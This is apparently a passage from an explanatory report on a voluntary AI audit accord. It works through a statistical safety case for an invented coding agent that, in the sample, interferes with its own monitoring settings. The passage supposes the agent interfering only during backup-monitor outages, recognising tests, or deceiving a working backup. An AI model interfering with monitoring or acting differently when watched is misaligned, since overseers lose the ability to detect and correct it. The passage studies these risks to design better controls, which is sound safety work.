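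The accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

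Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is sound. To examine a failure probability, an auditor would need the raw counts, the input distribution, the judge's error rates and enough access to run fresh random tests, and the accord guarantees none of these.

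### From a test result to a deployment claim

The sample report on the invented coding agent can illustrate such an argument. Suppose the company runs 20,000 tasks a month and wants to claim that the agent will average fewer than one undetected act of interference with its monitoring per month.

1. In 2,800 test runs, the agent interfered eight times, always on tasks where it could reach the monitoring settings. With 95% confidence, it does so on at most 20 in 10,000 tasks from October's mix.
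2. The share of tasks with the settings in reach has been as high as 1.7% in some weeks, compared with 1% in October. Allowing for this raises the limit to about 21 in 10,000.
3. The judge may catch as few as 78% of failures, going by the planted ones. The limit becomes about 27 in 10,000.
4. The agent behaves in use as it did in the tests, and the company won't change it without testing it again.
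5. A backup monitor on a separate machine caught all 300 planted attempts at interference, so it misses at most 1% of them. Unnoticed interference then occurs on at most 27 in a million tasks.
6. Over 20,000 tasks, that is about 0.5 a month.

Step 5 is the weakest step. It lowers the limit a hundredfold, a bigger change than all the other steps make, and it assumes that the agent's attempts are like the planted ones, which came at random times. If the agent interferes only when the backup is down, all its attempts go unnoticed, and the limit rises from 0.5 to 54 a month. Step 4 is also doubtful, but an error there would have a smaller effect. If the agent recognised the tests and actually interferes on 1 task in 100, the backup would still reduce 200 attempts a month to about two unnoticed ones.

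Planting another 3,000 attempts at random times wouldn't fix step 5, but the company could make the agent stop whenever the backup stops responding, and have engineers check that the agent can't override this. Whether the agent waits for an outage would then no longer matter, although it might still find a way to deceive a working backup.
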